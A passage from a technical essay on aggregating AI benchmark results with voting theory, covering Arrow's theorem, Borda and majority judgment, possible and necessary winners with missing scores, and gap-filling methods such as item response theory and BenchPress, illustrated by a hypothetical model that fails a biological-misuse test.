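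Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition concerns a fixed list of models whose rankings change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow blurred this with his example of a candidate who dies after the poll, which changes the list but not the preferences. Zhang and Hardt word the condition to cover both cases. The Borda count also violates the fixed-list version. In the earlier six-model example, if two of the middling models get worse at refusing and fall below D on biology, D gains two points and leads R by 22 to 21. D is as dangerous as before, but takes first place because two other models became more dangerous.

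Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem by adding a fourth model to the nine-task cycle from the first section:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Three | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Two | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

The first three models keep their order on every task when model 4 is added. Before the addition, models 1 and 2 tie for first with win rates of 10/27. Afterwards, the first three models have win rates of 16/36, 19/36 and 9/36, so model 2 leads alone. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but its formula gives 16/36, and the order is the same either way.) Model 2 gains the sole lead even though model 4 loses to it on all nine tasks. This example breaks a tie, whereas the example with D and R reverses a strict lead.

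There is a case for letting the other models affect how R and D are ranked. If several of them come between R and D on biology, D's failure is probably large, and a rule that uses only the order of the two would not reflect this. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, recount how the mathematician Laplace justified the Borda count in a similar way. He imagined judges who had real scores in mind but could report only an order, and found that the average score for each place was proportional to its Borda points.

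This argument is much weaker for AI models. A list of models is not a random sample, and four versions of one product could all score between 0.79 and 0.81. An evaluator who has the scores also doesn't need to estimate the size of a gap by counting the models inside it.

Voters can also manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. When benchmarks replace voters, whoever chooses which models to include can manipulate the ranking instead.

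A rule that satisfies independence is not necessarily safer. Pairwise majority satisfies it and ranks D above R by 4–1, whatever other models are on the list. But the Borda count puts R first when there are six or more models of this kind.

### Ways out that still use ranks

One response to Arrow's theorem is to drop the requirement that a rule handle every possible table. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement, called unrestricted domain, is unreasonable for benchmarks because their results follow regular patterns. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Under some of these patterns, pairwise majority cannot produce a cycle, and it also meets Arrow's other conditions.

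The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. A set of rankings is single-peaked if we can place the models along a line so that each test has a favourite position, and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three older OpenAI models answering questions about human ageing. Here the voters are three measures of performance:

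| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Brevity | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Accuracy ranks GPT-4-1106 first, brevity ranks GPT-4-0613 first and speed ranks GPT-3.5 first. All three rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in that order, meaning that models rank lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. GPT-4-0613 beats both of the others 2–1, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 2–1, so the majority result is a ranking with no cycles.

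The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works when the number of voters is odd. Among any three models on the line, no test ranks the middle one last, because the test's ranking would then have to fall and rise again along the line. But a cycle among three models requires each of them to come last on some test. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the standard three-voter cycle therefore cannot be single-peaked on any line.

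With an even number of tests, pairwise majority results may still fail to form a ranking. Suppose one test ranks three models C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A 2–0, so the results are not a consistent ranking. An evaluator can fix this by adding an imaginary test with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line.

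Group-separability is another pattern that prevents cycles when the number of tests is odd. It requires that every subset of the models can be split into two groups so that each test ranks all of one group above all of the other. Tests may disagree about which group is higher. Gordienko and colleagues expect this pattern when some models are both less accurate and less efficient than the rest, so that every measure puts them at the bottom.

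A dangerous model can still win when the rankings are both single-peaked and group-separable. Suppose all five tests rank the middling models in D's example in the same order. The rankings are then single-peaked on a line that starts with D, followed by R and the middling models in that order. Four tests peak at D. Biology peaks at R and falls on both sides, with only D on the left. The rankings are also group-separable, because every test puts D either above or below all the other models and the tests agree on the order of the rest. There is no cycle, and D beats every rival 4–1.

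Black's theorem also explains why this happens. On a single-peaked table, the winner is the model ranked first by the median test, which is the middle test when we order the tests by where their top-ranked models fall on the line. Four of the five tests rank D first, so the median test does too. A critical test that ranks a different model first from most of the others will be at one end of this order, where it doesn't affect which model wins.

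Gordienko and colleagues also consider near-agreement, in which any two tests rank at most one pair of models differently. This rules out D's profile, because D cannot be first on one test and last on another if there are three or more models. But D could still come first on four tests and second to R on biology, with the biology pass mark between their scores. D would then fail biology and R would pass, but D would still beat R 4–1.

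Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for these patterns first, and then checking directly whether the majority results form a ranking. If they don't, the evaluator looks for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator chooses from a shortlist, the top cycle, according to the purpose of the comparison. Someone worried about biological misuse could pick the safest model on that shortlist. In D's case, though, the procedure would end at the first step, with D as the winner.

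Another option is to relax the ordering condition so that A can tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that Arrow's remaining conditions then force an oligarchy, which is a group of tests that places A above B overall whenever every test in the group does. Each test in the group also has a veto, so if it ranks A above B, B cannot rank above A overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unpromising for a society, but a veto is more attractive for a critical test. If the biology test is in the group, D can never rank above R.

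This only partly solves the problem. If the group also includes a test on which D comes first, no model can rank above D either. D then ties with every other model and shares first place, so it still looks acceptable.

### Grades instead of ranks

The other main way to avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem is to use more information. Balinski and Laraki propose that judges grade each candidate on a shared scale, much as they do in figure skating or wine competitions. They call the scale a common language and their method majority judgment. A candidate's final grade is the median, the middle one when we list its grades from best to worst.

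Grading suits benchmarks well because most of them already measure each model separately. Ranking by median grade also solves the problem of independence, since a model's median depends only on its own grades, and adding or dropping other models cannot change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, if the number of judges is odd. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting.

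Suppose an evaluator converts the five test results into grades:

| Test | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Excellent | Good |
| Mathematics | Excellent | Good |
| Reasoning | Excellent | Good |
| Reward hacking | Excellent | Good |
| Biological misuse (critical) | Fail | Excellent |

D's median is "Excellent" and R's is "Good", so D ranks first. The grade "Fail" shows that D missed an absolute standard, which a rank would not show, but that grade doesn't affect D's median. D could fail a second test and keep the same median. With 25 tests, a model could fail 12 and still have a median of "Excellent".

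Majority judgment can still ignore D's failed test when it breaks a tie. When two medians are equal, it compares the grades on either side of the middle. If R improves to three grades of "Excellent" and two of "Good", both models have a median of "Excellent". D's second and fourth grades are both "Excellent", while R's are "Excellent" and "Good". D wins again, even though it has failed a critical test and R's worst grade is "Good".

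Balinski and Laraki have good reason to ignore extreme grades, since judges sometimes cheat. They mention a judge who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics, and note that many competitions throw out the highest and lowest grades as a precaution. The median gives similar protection against a developer who has trained a model to do well on one benchmark, because a single inflated grade can raise the median only by a limited amount. But a very low grade on a safety test seldom comes from a dishonest judge, and is more likely to be the result the evaluator most needs to know about.

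The method also requires grades to mean the same thing on every test. If judges set very different thresholds, their grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies again. Somebody therefore has to decide what refusal rate on biology deserves the same grade as a given score on coding. Awarding "Excellent" to the top quarter of models on each test would avoid that decision, but the grades would then depend on which models were included, so adding or removing one could again change how the others rank.

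Ranking models by their lowest grade instead of their median grade also meets the restated conditions, and it puts R above D. Arrow's theorem therefore does not exclude a rule that counts a single failure against a model, however well the model does on other tests.

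## What can be proved when comparisons are missing

All the proofs so far were for a full table, but half of the 24 cells in the first section's table of real safety results are empty. We can still reason about an incomplete table by considering every way of filling the gaps. If a model wins in all of them, the missing results can't change that. If it wins in some and loses in others, the recorded results alone aren't enough to determine whether it wins.

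### Possible and necessary winners

A partial tournament records which model beats which but leaves some pairs undecided. A completion adds a winner for each undecided pair. Under a given voting rule, a model is a possible winner if the rule selects it in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if the rule selects it in every completion. Konczak and Lang introduced both ideas in 2005, and Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* surveys the work that followed.

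Alqithami gives an example with three models. A beats B and B beats C, but nobody has compared A with C. If A beats C, A is the Condorcet winner, and the top cycle and the uncovered set each contain only A. If C beats A, the models form a cycle and both sets contain all three. A is therefore a necessary winner under either rule, while B and C are only possible winners.

Condorcet winners are the easiest case. A model is a possible Condorcet winner if it has no recorded loss, because a completion can then give it a win in every undecided pair. It is a necessary Condorcet winner only if it has a recorded win over every other model, because it could lose any undecided pair.

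In the first section's table, GPT-6.2 Astra has beaten three models and Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten one, and neither has lost. Both are possible Condorcet winners, but neither is a necessary one. The other four have each lost at least once, which rules them out. There may be no Condorcet winner, since Grok 4.7 could beat Astra and Astra could beat Opus. Aziz and colleagues prove that a partial tournament guarantees a Condorcet winner in only two situations. Either one model has a recorded win over every other model, or exactly two models are unbeaten and each has a recorded win over all the rest.

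A model that nobody has tested has no recorded losses, so it is always a possible winner. Lang makes the same point about candidates who join an election late, and extends it to any reasonable voting rule. A model that has taken only the tests it does well on is also a possible winner, for the same reason.

### When a lead settles a pair

So far we have treated a pair as decided whenever one model leads on the tests that both have taken. But a 1–0 lead can become a 1–3 loss if three tests remain. Aziz and colleagues allow for this by recording how many tests each model has won against each rival. The two models' wins can add up to less than the total number of tests, because some results may be missing. A pair is then decided only when one model has won more than half of that total.

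The first section's table has four tests, so a model must beat another on three of them to settle the pair. Only Astra's wins over GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, and Sol's win over Neon, meet that standard. On this stricter count, every model except Sol and Neon is a possible Condorcet winner. Publishing more results makes a model easier to rule out. Sol and Neon have three published scores each, while three of the other four models have only one.

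The stricter count has the advantage that new results can only remove possible winners and add necessary ones, as long as the recorded scores stand. An evaluator who has proved that a model cannot win will therefore not have to retract that when more results arrive.

Whether a lead is settled depends on which tests are on the list. If an evaluator planned five tests and two have missing scores, a 2–1 lead is unsettled. If the evaluator drops those two tests, the same lead becomes a settled majority of three. The evaluator therefore needs to fix the list before seeing who has published which scores.

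### How gaps can help a dangerous model

Missing scores can create a cycle that the full results do not contain. Suppose three tests each cover only two of three models:

| Test | Models tested | Recorded result | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A ahead of B | A, B, D |
| 2 | B and D | B ahead of D | A, B, D |
| 3 | D and A | D ahead of A | D, A, B |

Each model is missing only one score. In the recorded results, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, so D is in the top cycle and the uncovered set, and it ties for first place under Copeland's rule and minimax. But the full rankings contain no cycle. A beats B 3–0, A beats D 2–1 and B beats D 2–1, so D loses to both rivals.

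The recorded results are also compatible with D winning outright. On each test, the missing model could come first, second or third, so there are 27 ways to complete the rankings. D beats both rivals in eight of these, loses to both in eight, and beats only one in another eight that contain no cycle. The remaining three contain a cycle.

When nearly every candidate is a possible winner, Lang describes counting the completions in which each candidate wins as an option. A candidate's share of the completions is its probability of winning only if every completion is equally likely, which is doubtful if a developer has withheld its worst results. Statistical methods for filling in missing scores replace the assumption of equal likelihood with more specific assumptions.

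Missing scores can also reverse a result. Suppose D beats every rival on coding and mathematics, but loses to every rival on reasoning, reward hacking and the critical test, biological misuse. With all five results, D loses to each rival 3–2. Now suppose D's scores for reasoning and biological misuse are missing, although its rivals have published theirs. D beats every rival 2–1 on the shared tests, which makes it the apparent Condorcet winner.

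Hiding one loss would give D only a 2–2 tie. In general, a model with w wins and l losses against a rival needs to hide l − w + 1 losses to take the lead. This number depends only on the margin, so a model that trails 13–12 on 25 tests also needs to hide just two.

The stricter count prevents this mistake. D has two wins out of five and needs three, so it has not settled any of its comparisons and is a possible winner but not a necessary one.

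The stricter count doesn't stop D from winning in the earlier example, where it came first on four tests and failed biology. If its biology score is missing, D leads every rival 4–0 with one test left. No biology result could change the outcome, so D is a necessary Condorcet winner. "Necessary" describes only D's place in the ranking, so a necessary winner can still be dangerous.

### Completing the rankings or the tournament

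There are two ways to fill the gaps, and they can give different answers. One is to place the missing models in each test's ranking and then work out the head-to-head results. The other is to skip the rankings and choose a winner for each undecided pair. Aziz and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example like this one:

| Test | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, D |
| Reward hacking | D, B, A |
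| Biological misuse (critical) | A ahead of B, D not tested |

A beats B 2–1 whatever D's biology score is. D is tied 1–1 with both A and B on the other two tests, so the biology test decides both comparisons.

The winners of the two missing comparisons can be chosen separately, so the tournament has four possible completions. In one of them, B beats D and D beats A. Since A beats B, this makes a cycle, so B is a possible member of the top cycle. But no biology score for D could produce that cycle, because the biology test would have to rank B above D and D above A, and it already ranks A above B.

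If we complete the ranking instead, D can take only three places on the biology test. If D comes first, it beats both rivals. If it comes second or third, A beats both rivals, so B never wins.

Every completion of the rankings produces a completion of the tournament, but some completions of the tournament don't match any completion of the rankings. If we check completions of the tournament instead, we may therefore count too many possible winners and too few necessary ones. These errors are on the cautious side, because if D cannot win in any completion of the tournament, it cannot win in any completion of the rankings either.

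### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Checking completions one by one soon becomes impractical, because ten undecided pairs have 1,024 completions and 45 have more than 35 trillion. Computer scientists therefore look for algorithms that don't check every completion. A problem is called tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. No such algorithm is known for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, which the table below labels "hard".

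Aziz and colleagues studied the problem for partial tournaments, and Xia and Conitzer studied it for partial rankings in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*.

| Rule | Tournament: possible winner | Tournament: necessary winner | Rankings: possible winner | Rankings: necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
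| Copeland | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Borda count | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Minimax | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For partial tournaments, both questions are also fast for the top cycle and the uncovered set.

Fast methods for checking whether D can win usually start by awarding D every undecided comparison it is in. Under the Borda count, for example, the algorithm then checks whether the other undecided comparisons can be settled so that no rival overtakes D. This is the same problem as working out whether a sports team can still win its league. To check whether D is a necessary winner, the algorithm instead makes D lose every undecided comparison, then gives each rival in turn its best possible results and checks whether that rival overtakes D.

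Partial rankings are harder because the missing comparisons depend on one another. Moving D up five places on a test, for example, changes its comparisons with five rivals at once. Xia and Conitzer show that the possible-winner problem for the Borda count remains hard even when each ranking leaves at most four pairs undecided.

These results apply when the number of models can grow without limit. Xia and Conitzer note that if the number is capped and every test has one vote, both questions are tractable for any rule whose winner is quick to compute. The difficulty therefore matters little to a buyer comparing five models. With dozens of models, exact answers may be impractical to compute, and the buyer may have to complete the tournament instead of the rankings and accept a list of possible winners that is too long.

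An algorithm can quickly list every model that might belong to the uncovered set, but deciding whether a particular group of models could be the entire set is NP-complete. An evaluator can therefore quickly learn that A, B and D could each be members without learning whether the three together could be the entire set.

### Certificates for the uncovered set

A few recorded results can prove that a model is in the uncovered set, or outside it, whatever the missing results are. Such results are called a certificate. A model is in the uncovered set if, for every other model, it either beats that model or beats a third model that does. If the recorded results already include all the wins needed to meet this condition, no missing result can remove the model from the set.

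Proving that D is outside the set requires a single rival that is certain to cover D. The rival must have a recorded win over D. For every third model, either that model must have a recorded win over D, or the rival must have a recorded win over that model. These results ensure that the rival beats every model D beats.

Suppose we know only four of the six results in the four-model example from the section on complete comparisons: A beats C, A beats D, C beats B and C beats D.

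- A is certainly in the uncovered set. It beats C and D directly, and it reaches B through C.
- D is certainly outside it. C beats D and also beats B, while A beats D, so C covers D even if D beats B.
- B and C are undecided. If A beats B, A is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the set. If B beats A, then B and C are members too.

Each of the two certificates uses three results. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) prove in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* that with m models, m − 1 results are always enough to certify a member of the uncovered set. For ten models, that is nine of the 45 pairs. The same number is enough to certify a member of the top cycle.

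Alqithami uses both kinds of certificate to build an inner list of models that are certainly in the uncovered set and an outer list of models that have not been ruled out. The true set always lies between the two lists, so if they match, an evaluator knows the whole set even though some comparisons are missing.

A short certificate is easy to check but may be hard to find. *BlitzRank* (2026) cites a result by Dey that finding the winners under most tournament solutions can require a number of comparisons proportional to the square of the number of models. An evaluator may therefore have to compare a fixed share of all pairs of models to find the winning set, even though nine results can prove that one model belongs to it.

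A certificate proves that a model belongs to the set only if every result in it is right, though the model may still belong if one is wrong. If each of the nine results is 95 percent likely to be right, Alqithami's formula guarantees only a 55 percent chance that all nine are right, or 63 percent if the errors are independent.

A cautious evaluator may be unable to certify most candidates either way. Alqithami sampled ballots from each of the 36 sets of human preferences mentioned earlier and counted a comparison as known only if its confidence interval excluded a tie. The certificates decided about 21 percent of the candidates' statuses with 10 percent of the ballots, and about 46 percent with 25 percent of the ballots. None of these decisions contradicted the full set of ballots, although Alqithami warns that this does not prove the method is free of errors.

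### Proving that a model loses

A buyer worried about a dangerous model, D, may only need to know that D will not win. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, August 2026) shows when recorded results guarantee that a candidate loses. A necessary loser is a candidate that loses in every completion, which is the same as not being a possible winner. The paper's original purpose was to explain election results to disappointed people, who are more likely to accept a decision if given reasons.

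For the top cycle, a "one-way frontier" proves that D is a necessary loser. This frontier exists when every model in some group that excludes D has a recorded win over every model outside the group. No chain of wins can then lead from D into the group. With ten models, the frontier takes nine results if the group is a single Condorcet winner and 25 if the group has five models.

Under Copeland's rule, counting D's losses can be enough to prove that it cannot come first. Ten models have 45 pairwise comparisons, an average of 4.5 wins each. If D has five recorded losses, it can win at most four comparisons, so some other model must win at least five and rank above D. This is true whatever the results of the comparisons that don't involve D.

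A similar argument works for the Borda count. With ten models and five tests, the average score is 22.5 points, and D can get at most 45. Once D has lost 23 comparisons with rivals across the five tests, it can reach at most 22 points, so some other model must score higher. If D could still score above the average, a proof has to find a group of rivals whose average score is certain to be higher than D's best possible score. A theorem that Schwartz proved in the 1960s for sports leagues shows that such a group exists if and only if D is a necessary loser.

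The table below applies the formulas in the two papers to ten models and five tests. The first three rules use only the winner of each pair, and there are 45 pairs. The last two also use how many tests support each win, so the table counts each pair once per test, for a total of 225 comparisons. Each range covers the sizes of the smallest proofs in different tournaments.

| Rule | Comparisons in total | Needed to prove that a model wins | Needed to prove that a model loses |
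|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 45 | 9 | 9 to 25 |
| Uncovered set | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| Copeland | 45 | 9 to 36 | 5 to 10 |
| Minimax | 225 | 27 to 45 | 13 to 30 |
| Borda count | 225 | 41 to 198 | 23 to 46 |

Proving that a model wins can take far more comparison results than proving that it loses, except under the top cycle and the uncovered set. This helps anyone who wants to keep a particular model out of first place.

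However, every such proof needs at least one recorded result in which D did badly. A model with no recorded losses could still win every comparison, so a developer that publishes only its successes makes its model impossible to rule out. Under every rule in the table except the Borda count, D also can't be ruled out when it really is the majority's choice. For example, if D comes first on four of five tests, it is the Condorcet winner in the complete results, so no true set of results can prove that it loses. The Borda count can still reject D, as it did earlier with six models on the list, and enough recorded results can then prove that D loses.

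### Three ways to read a gap

Most rankings give a single answer based on one reading of a missing score, rather than covering every completion. The table shows the results of three common readings for the two examples in which gaps helped D.

| Reading | Three models, three tests | D and its rivals on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | Cycle, with each win 1–0 | D beats every rival 2–1 |
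| Treat it as a tie | Cycle, with each win 2–1 | D beats every rival 3–2 |
| Treat it as a loss | Cycle, with each win 2–1 | D loses to every rival 3–2 |
| Full results | D loses to both rivals | D loses to every rival 3–2 |

If we ignore the missing comparisons, we can conclude that D did better on the shared tests, but not that it is better overall, unless it has already won more than half of the tests on the full list. Huang draws a similar distinction for AI agents. A leaderboard score summarises one evaluation, while a claim that one agent is better than another also needs a stated target and a rule for deciding.

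*ParEvalLayer* (2026) shows how misleading a comparison can be when evaluators run AI agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks but still have to give a verdict. With a quarter of the tasks chosen evenly from SWE-bench Lite or AppWorld, 99.96 percent of the comparisons lacked task groups that the full comparison required. On tau-bench, a selection designed to save money used 11.5 percent of the cost on average, but it never covered all the required groups and wrongly rejected four out of five real leads at a threshold of five percentage points. The paper recommends reporting unresolved comparisons separately from wrong ones, because an accuracy figure that covers only the decided cases can make an incomplete comparison look complete.

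Counting a missing test as a tie rarely changes the result compared with ignoring it. Each model gets half a vote for the missing test, so whichever model was ahead on the shared tests stays ahead. If two models share no tests, however, ignoring the gaps leaves the pair undecided, while counting them as ties records a tie even though no test compared the two models.

These invented ties can make an untested model look acceptable, though nothing can be concluded from them. Under the usual version of Copeland's rule, a tie is worth half a point, so an untested model that ties with nine rivals gets 4.5 points. A rival that passes the critical test but beats only three of the other eight tested models gets 3.5, including half a point for its tie with the untested model. The untested model ranks higher even though nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Alqithami finds a similar effect in a score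 that estimates whether a model is in the uncovered set. If every comparison is missing and each counts as a tie, every model scores 0.625 out of 1, which looks like mild evidence of membership.

Treating a missing result as a loss puts D below every model that took the test. This rule gives the right answer in the five-test example, because both of D's missing results really were losses. It doesn't remove the cycle in the other example, because all three models have a missing result and each is penalised once.

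Whether a gap should count against a model depends on why the score is missing. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) describes the same difficulty with journal rankings, where a journal may be absent from a list because it is poor or because it was irrelevant to whoever made the list. Lang likewise distinguishes ballots that list only a voter's favourites, where the omitted candidates belong at the bottom, from ballots that list only the candidates a voter knows, where the omitted candidates could belong anywhere. A score that a developer measured and withheld is more like the first case, and a test that nobody ran is like the second.

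Under the strict reading, a blank counts as last place, so a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad score. But this also penalises a safe model that nobody has paid to test. If D loses under this reading, a cautious reader may conclude that D has not been shown to be better, but not that it is worse. If D wins even when every missing comparison goes against it, the reader may conclude that D would win with the full results.

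To check whether D could fail the critical test and still win, an evaluator can mark the missing critical result as a fail and leave the other gaps open. Suppose test 1 in the three-model example is critical, and both A and B passed it. If D fails, it must come last on that test, which leaves nine of the 27 completions. B beats D in all nine, and D is in the top cycle in only one. In the five-test example, failing biology makes D's record 2–2 against every rival, so D can still come first if it does well enough on reasoning. If D has already come first on the other four tests, it is the Condorcet winner in every completion, including those in which it fails biology.

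## Experiments that delete or fill in scores

The proofs show that a few missing scores can change the winner, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers start with a table whose full ranking they know, delete some scores and check how much the ranking changes. Some ranking methods use only the remaining scores, while others fill the gaps with estimates.

### Averaging over every compatible ranking

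*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Borda count to tests that some models have not taken. The method uses every full ranking compatible with the recorded one. Suppose a test ranks A above B, and C has not taken it. C could come first, second or third, so there are three compatible rankings. A is ahead of C in two of them, so A gets two-thirds of a point against C, and C gets one-third. If neither of two models has taken the test, each gets half a point against the other. The method adds up each model's points over all the tests and ranks the models by their totals.

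Listing every compatible ranking would take too long with more than about ten models, but a formula gives the shares directly. If k models have taken the test, an untested model is ahead of the tested model in r-th place in r out of every k + 1 compatible rankings. The untested model's shares against all the other models add up to (m − 1)/2 points, where m is the number of models on the list, and this is exactly the average number of points on a test.

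Himmi and colleagues randomly deleted task scores from GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM, four collections of language tasks. They compared the rankings before and after the deletions by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. With roughly 5 to 40 percent of the scores removed, the correlation was more than 0.10 higher for their method than for simple averaging.

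This result shows that the method is more stable, but not that it is more accurate, because the experiment compared each method with its own ranking of the full table. Ranking the systems alphabetically would score a perfect 1 on this measure. The two methods also produced very different rankings. The average correlation between them ranged from 0.17 on GLUE to 0.36 on GEM, and on GLUE they ranked the same system first only 10 percent of the time.

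Giving a model an average result on a test it hasn't taken helps it if it would have come last. In the six-model example from the section on Arrow's theorem, the dangerous model D came first on four tests and last on biology, and the Borda count put the safer rival R ahead by 21 points to 20. If D's biology score is missing, D gets 2.5 points on that test instead of 0, while R loses a sixth of a point, so D wins by 22.5 to about 20.8.

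### When models skip the hard tests

Random deletion is a mild form of missing data, because it affects good and bad results alike. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated a worse case, in which some systems take mostly easy tests and others mostly hard ones. It compared simple averaging with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In the version Kang uses, the probability that a system succeeds on an item is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 1/2, a system has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on an item whose difficulty equals its ability.

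Suppose a system with an ability of 2 takes only items of difficulty 1, and a system with an ability of −0.5 takes only items of difficulty −1.5. If a is 1, both succeed about 73 percent of the time, so they tie when ranked by average score. Item response theory can separate the two if other systems have attempted both kinds of item, because those other systems' results show which kind is harder.

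Kang simulated four kinds of evaluation and repeated each one 20 times. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the true one, measured by Spearman's correlation, which is also 1 for a perfect match.

| Simulated evaluation | Systems × items | Results missing | Simple average | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 12 × 8 | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 10 × 6 | 35% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
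| Self-driving cars | 10 × 6 | 40% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 8 × 6 | 33% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the cybersecurity simulation, the simple average put the third-best product first. The second-best product fell to fifth because it had mostly faced sophisticated attacks.

Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70 percent, along with the range of difficulty, for ten systems and ten items. The simple average's correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.24 in the most extreme case when the gaps depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were random. Random deletions like those of Himmi and colleagues therefore probably understate the damage when developers choose which results to publish.

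The correlation for item response theory stayed at 0.993 or above throughout, but the experiment favoured this method. Kang generated the data from the item response model itself and acknowledges that this helps methods that account for difficulty. Each simulated system also had a single ability that applied to every item, so the simulations never included a model like D, which is strong in general but unusually weak on one item.

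### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They predict a model's score as σ(slope × (capility − difficulty)), where each model has one capability number and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. They fit these numbers to the recorded scores. They can then compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks those two took.

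The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about 19 percent of the possible total. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. Because the formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, they had to fix the scale. They gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5.

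On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The comparison used the same scores that determined the capability numbers, so it doesn't test how well the formula fills gaps.

The formula made larger errors for models with particular strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, its prediction was too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If those Claude scores had been missing, the formula would have filled in scores that were too high.

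Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their method also depends on how the benchmarks are divided, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without changing any model's answers.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* introduces BenchPress, a method that predicts all of a model's missing scores from the available ones. It first rescales percentages so that a difference near 0 or 100 counts for more than the same difference near 50. It then takes the average score in the table and adjusts it for how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. Finally, it adds a correction based on two hidden factors, which it estimates from patterns across the whole table.

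Two factors are enough because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The main pattern in the completed table is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second pattern separates coding and long documents from web research and competition mathematics.

Only 23.3 percent of the cells in the original table had scores. To test BenchPress, the researchers repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they filled each gap with the benchmark's average.

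BenchPress also preserved most of the order on each benchmark. On the median benchmark, it ranked 83.8 percent of pairs of models correctly, and 92.1 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. It was less reliable at finding the best models, recovering about 72 percent of those that belonged in the top tenth.

A harder test predicted the scores of 27 models, using only a few of each model's own scores and the scores of models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. A company could therefore run a handful of benchmarks on a new model and get a fair idea of its scores on most of the others.

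The predictions are much less useful for deciding whether a model has passed a test. The method's ranges, which should contain the true score 90 percent of the time, were about 27 points wide. If the method predicted a score of 90, a range centred on it would reach below 77, so the prediction would not show that the model had met a pass mark of 80.

### Recovering a whole winning set

Alqithami tested whether an evaluator can recover a winning set when some comparisons are missing. The method, Soft Tournament Equilibrium, scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on how close it comes to belonging to the top cycle or the uncovered set. These scores change gradually as the evidence changes, so Alqithami could use them to train a neural network to recover the sets.

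The network trained on simulated tournaments with 12 candidates and then worked on larger ones. In the first set of simulations, a quarter of the comparisons were missing by design, and each remaining comparison had a 20 percent chance of a tie.

Alqithami measured the overlap between the chosen set and the true one as twice the number of candidates they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the true set has eight members and the network chooses those eight plus four others, the overlap is 16/20, or 0.8.

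In a later set of simulations with 24 candidates, the best version had an average overlap of 0.668 with the true uncovered set. Two networks that predicted membership directly averaged 0.633 and 0.629. These averages exclude tournaments where the true set contained only one candidate or all of them.

The best version recovered the exact set only 1.16 percent of the time, compared with 2.02 and 2.53 percent for the other two networks. With 48 candidates, it chose an average of 26 when the true set had about 13. Someone choosing an AI model from such a list would have to check about twice as many candidates as necessary, and some true members could still be missing.

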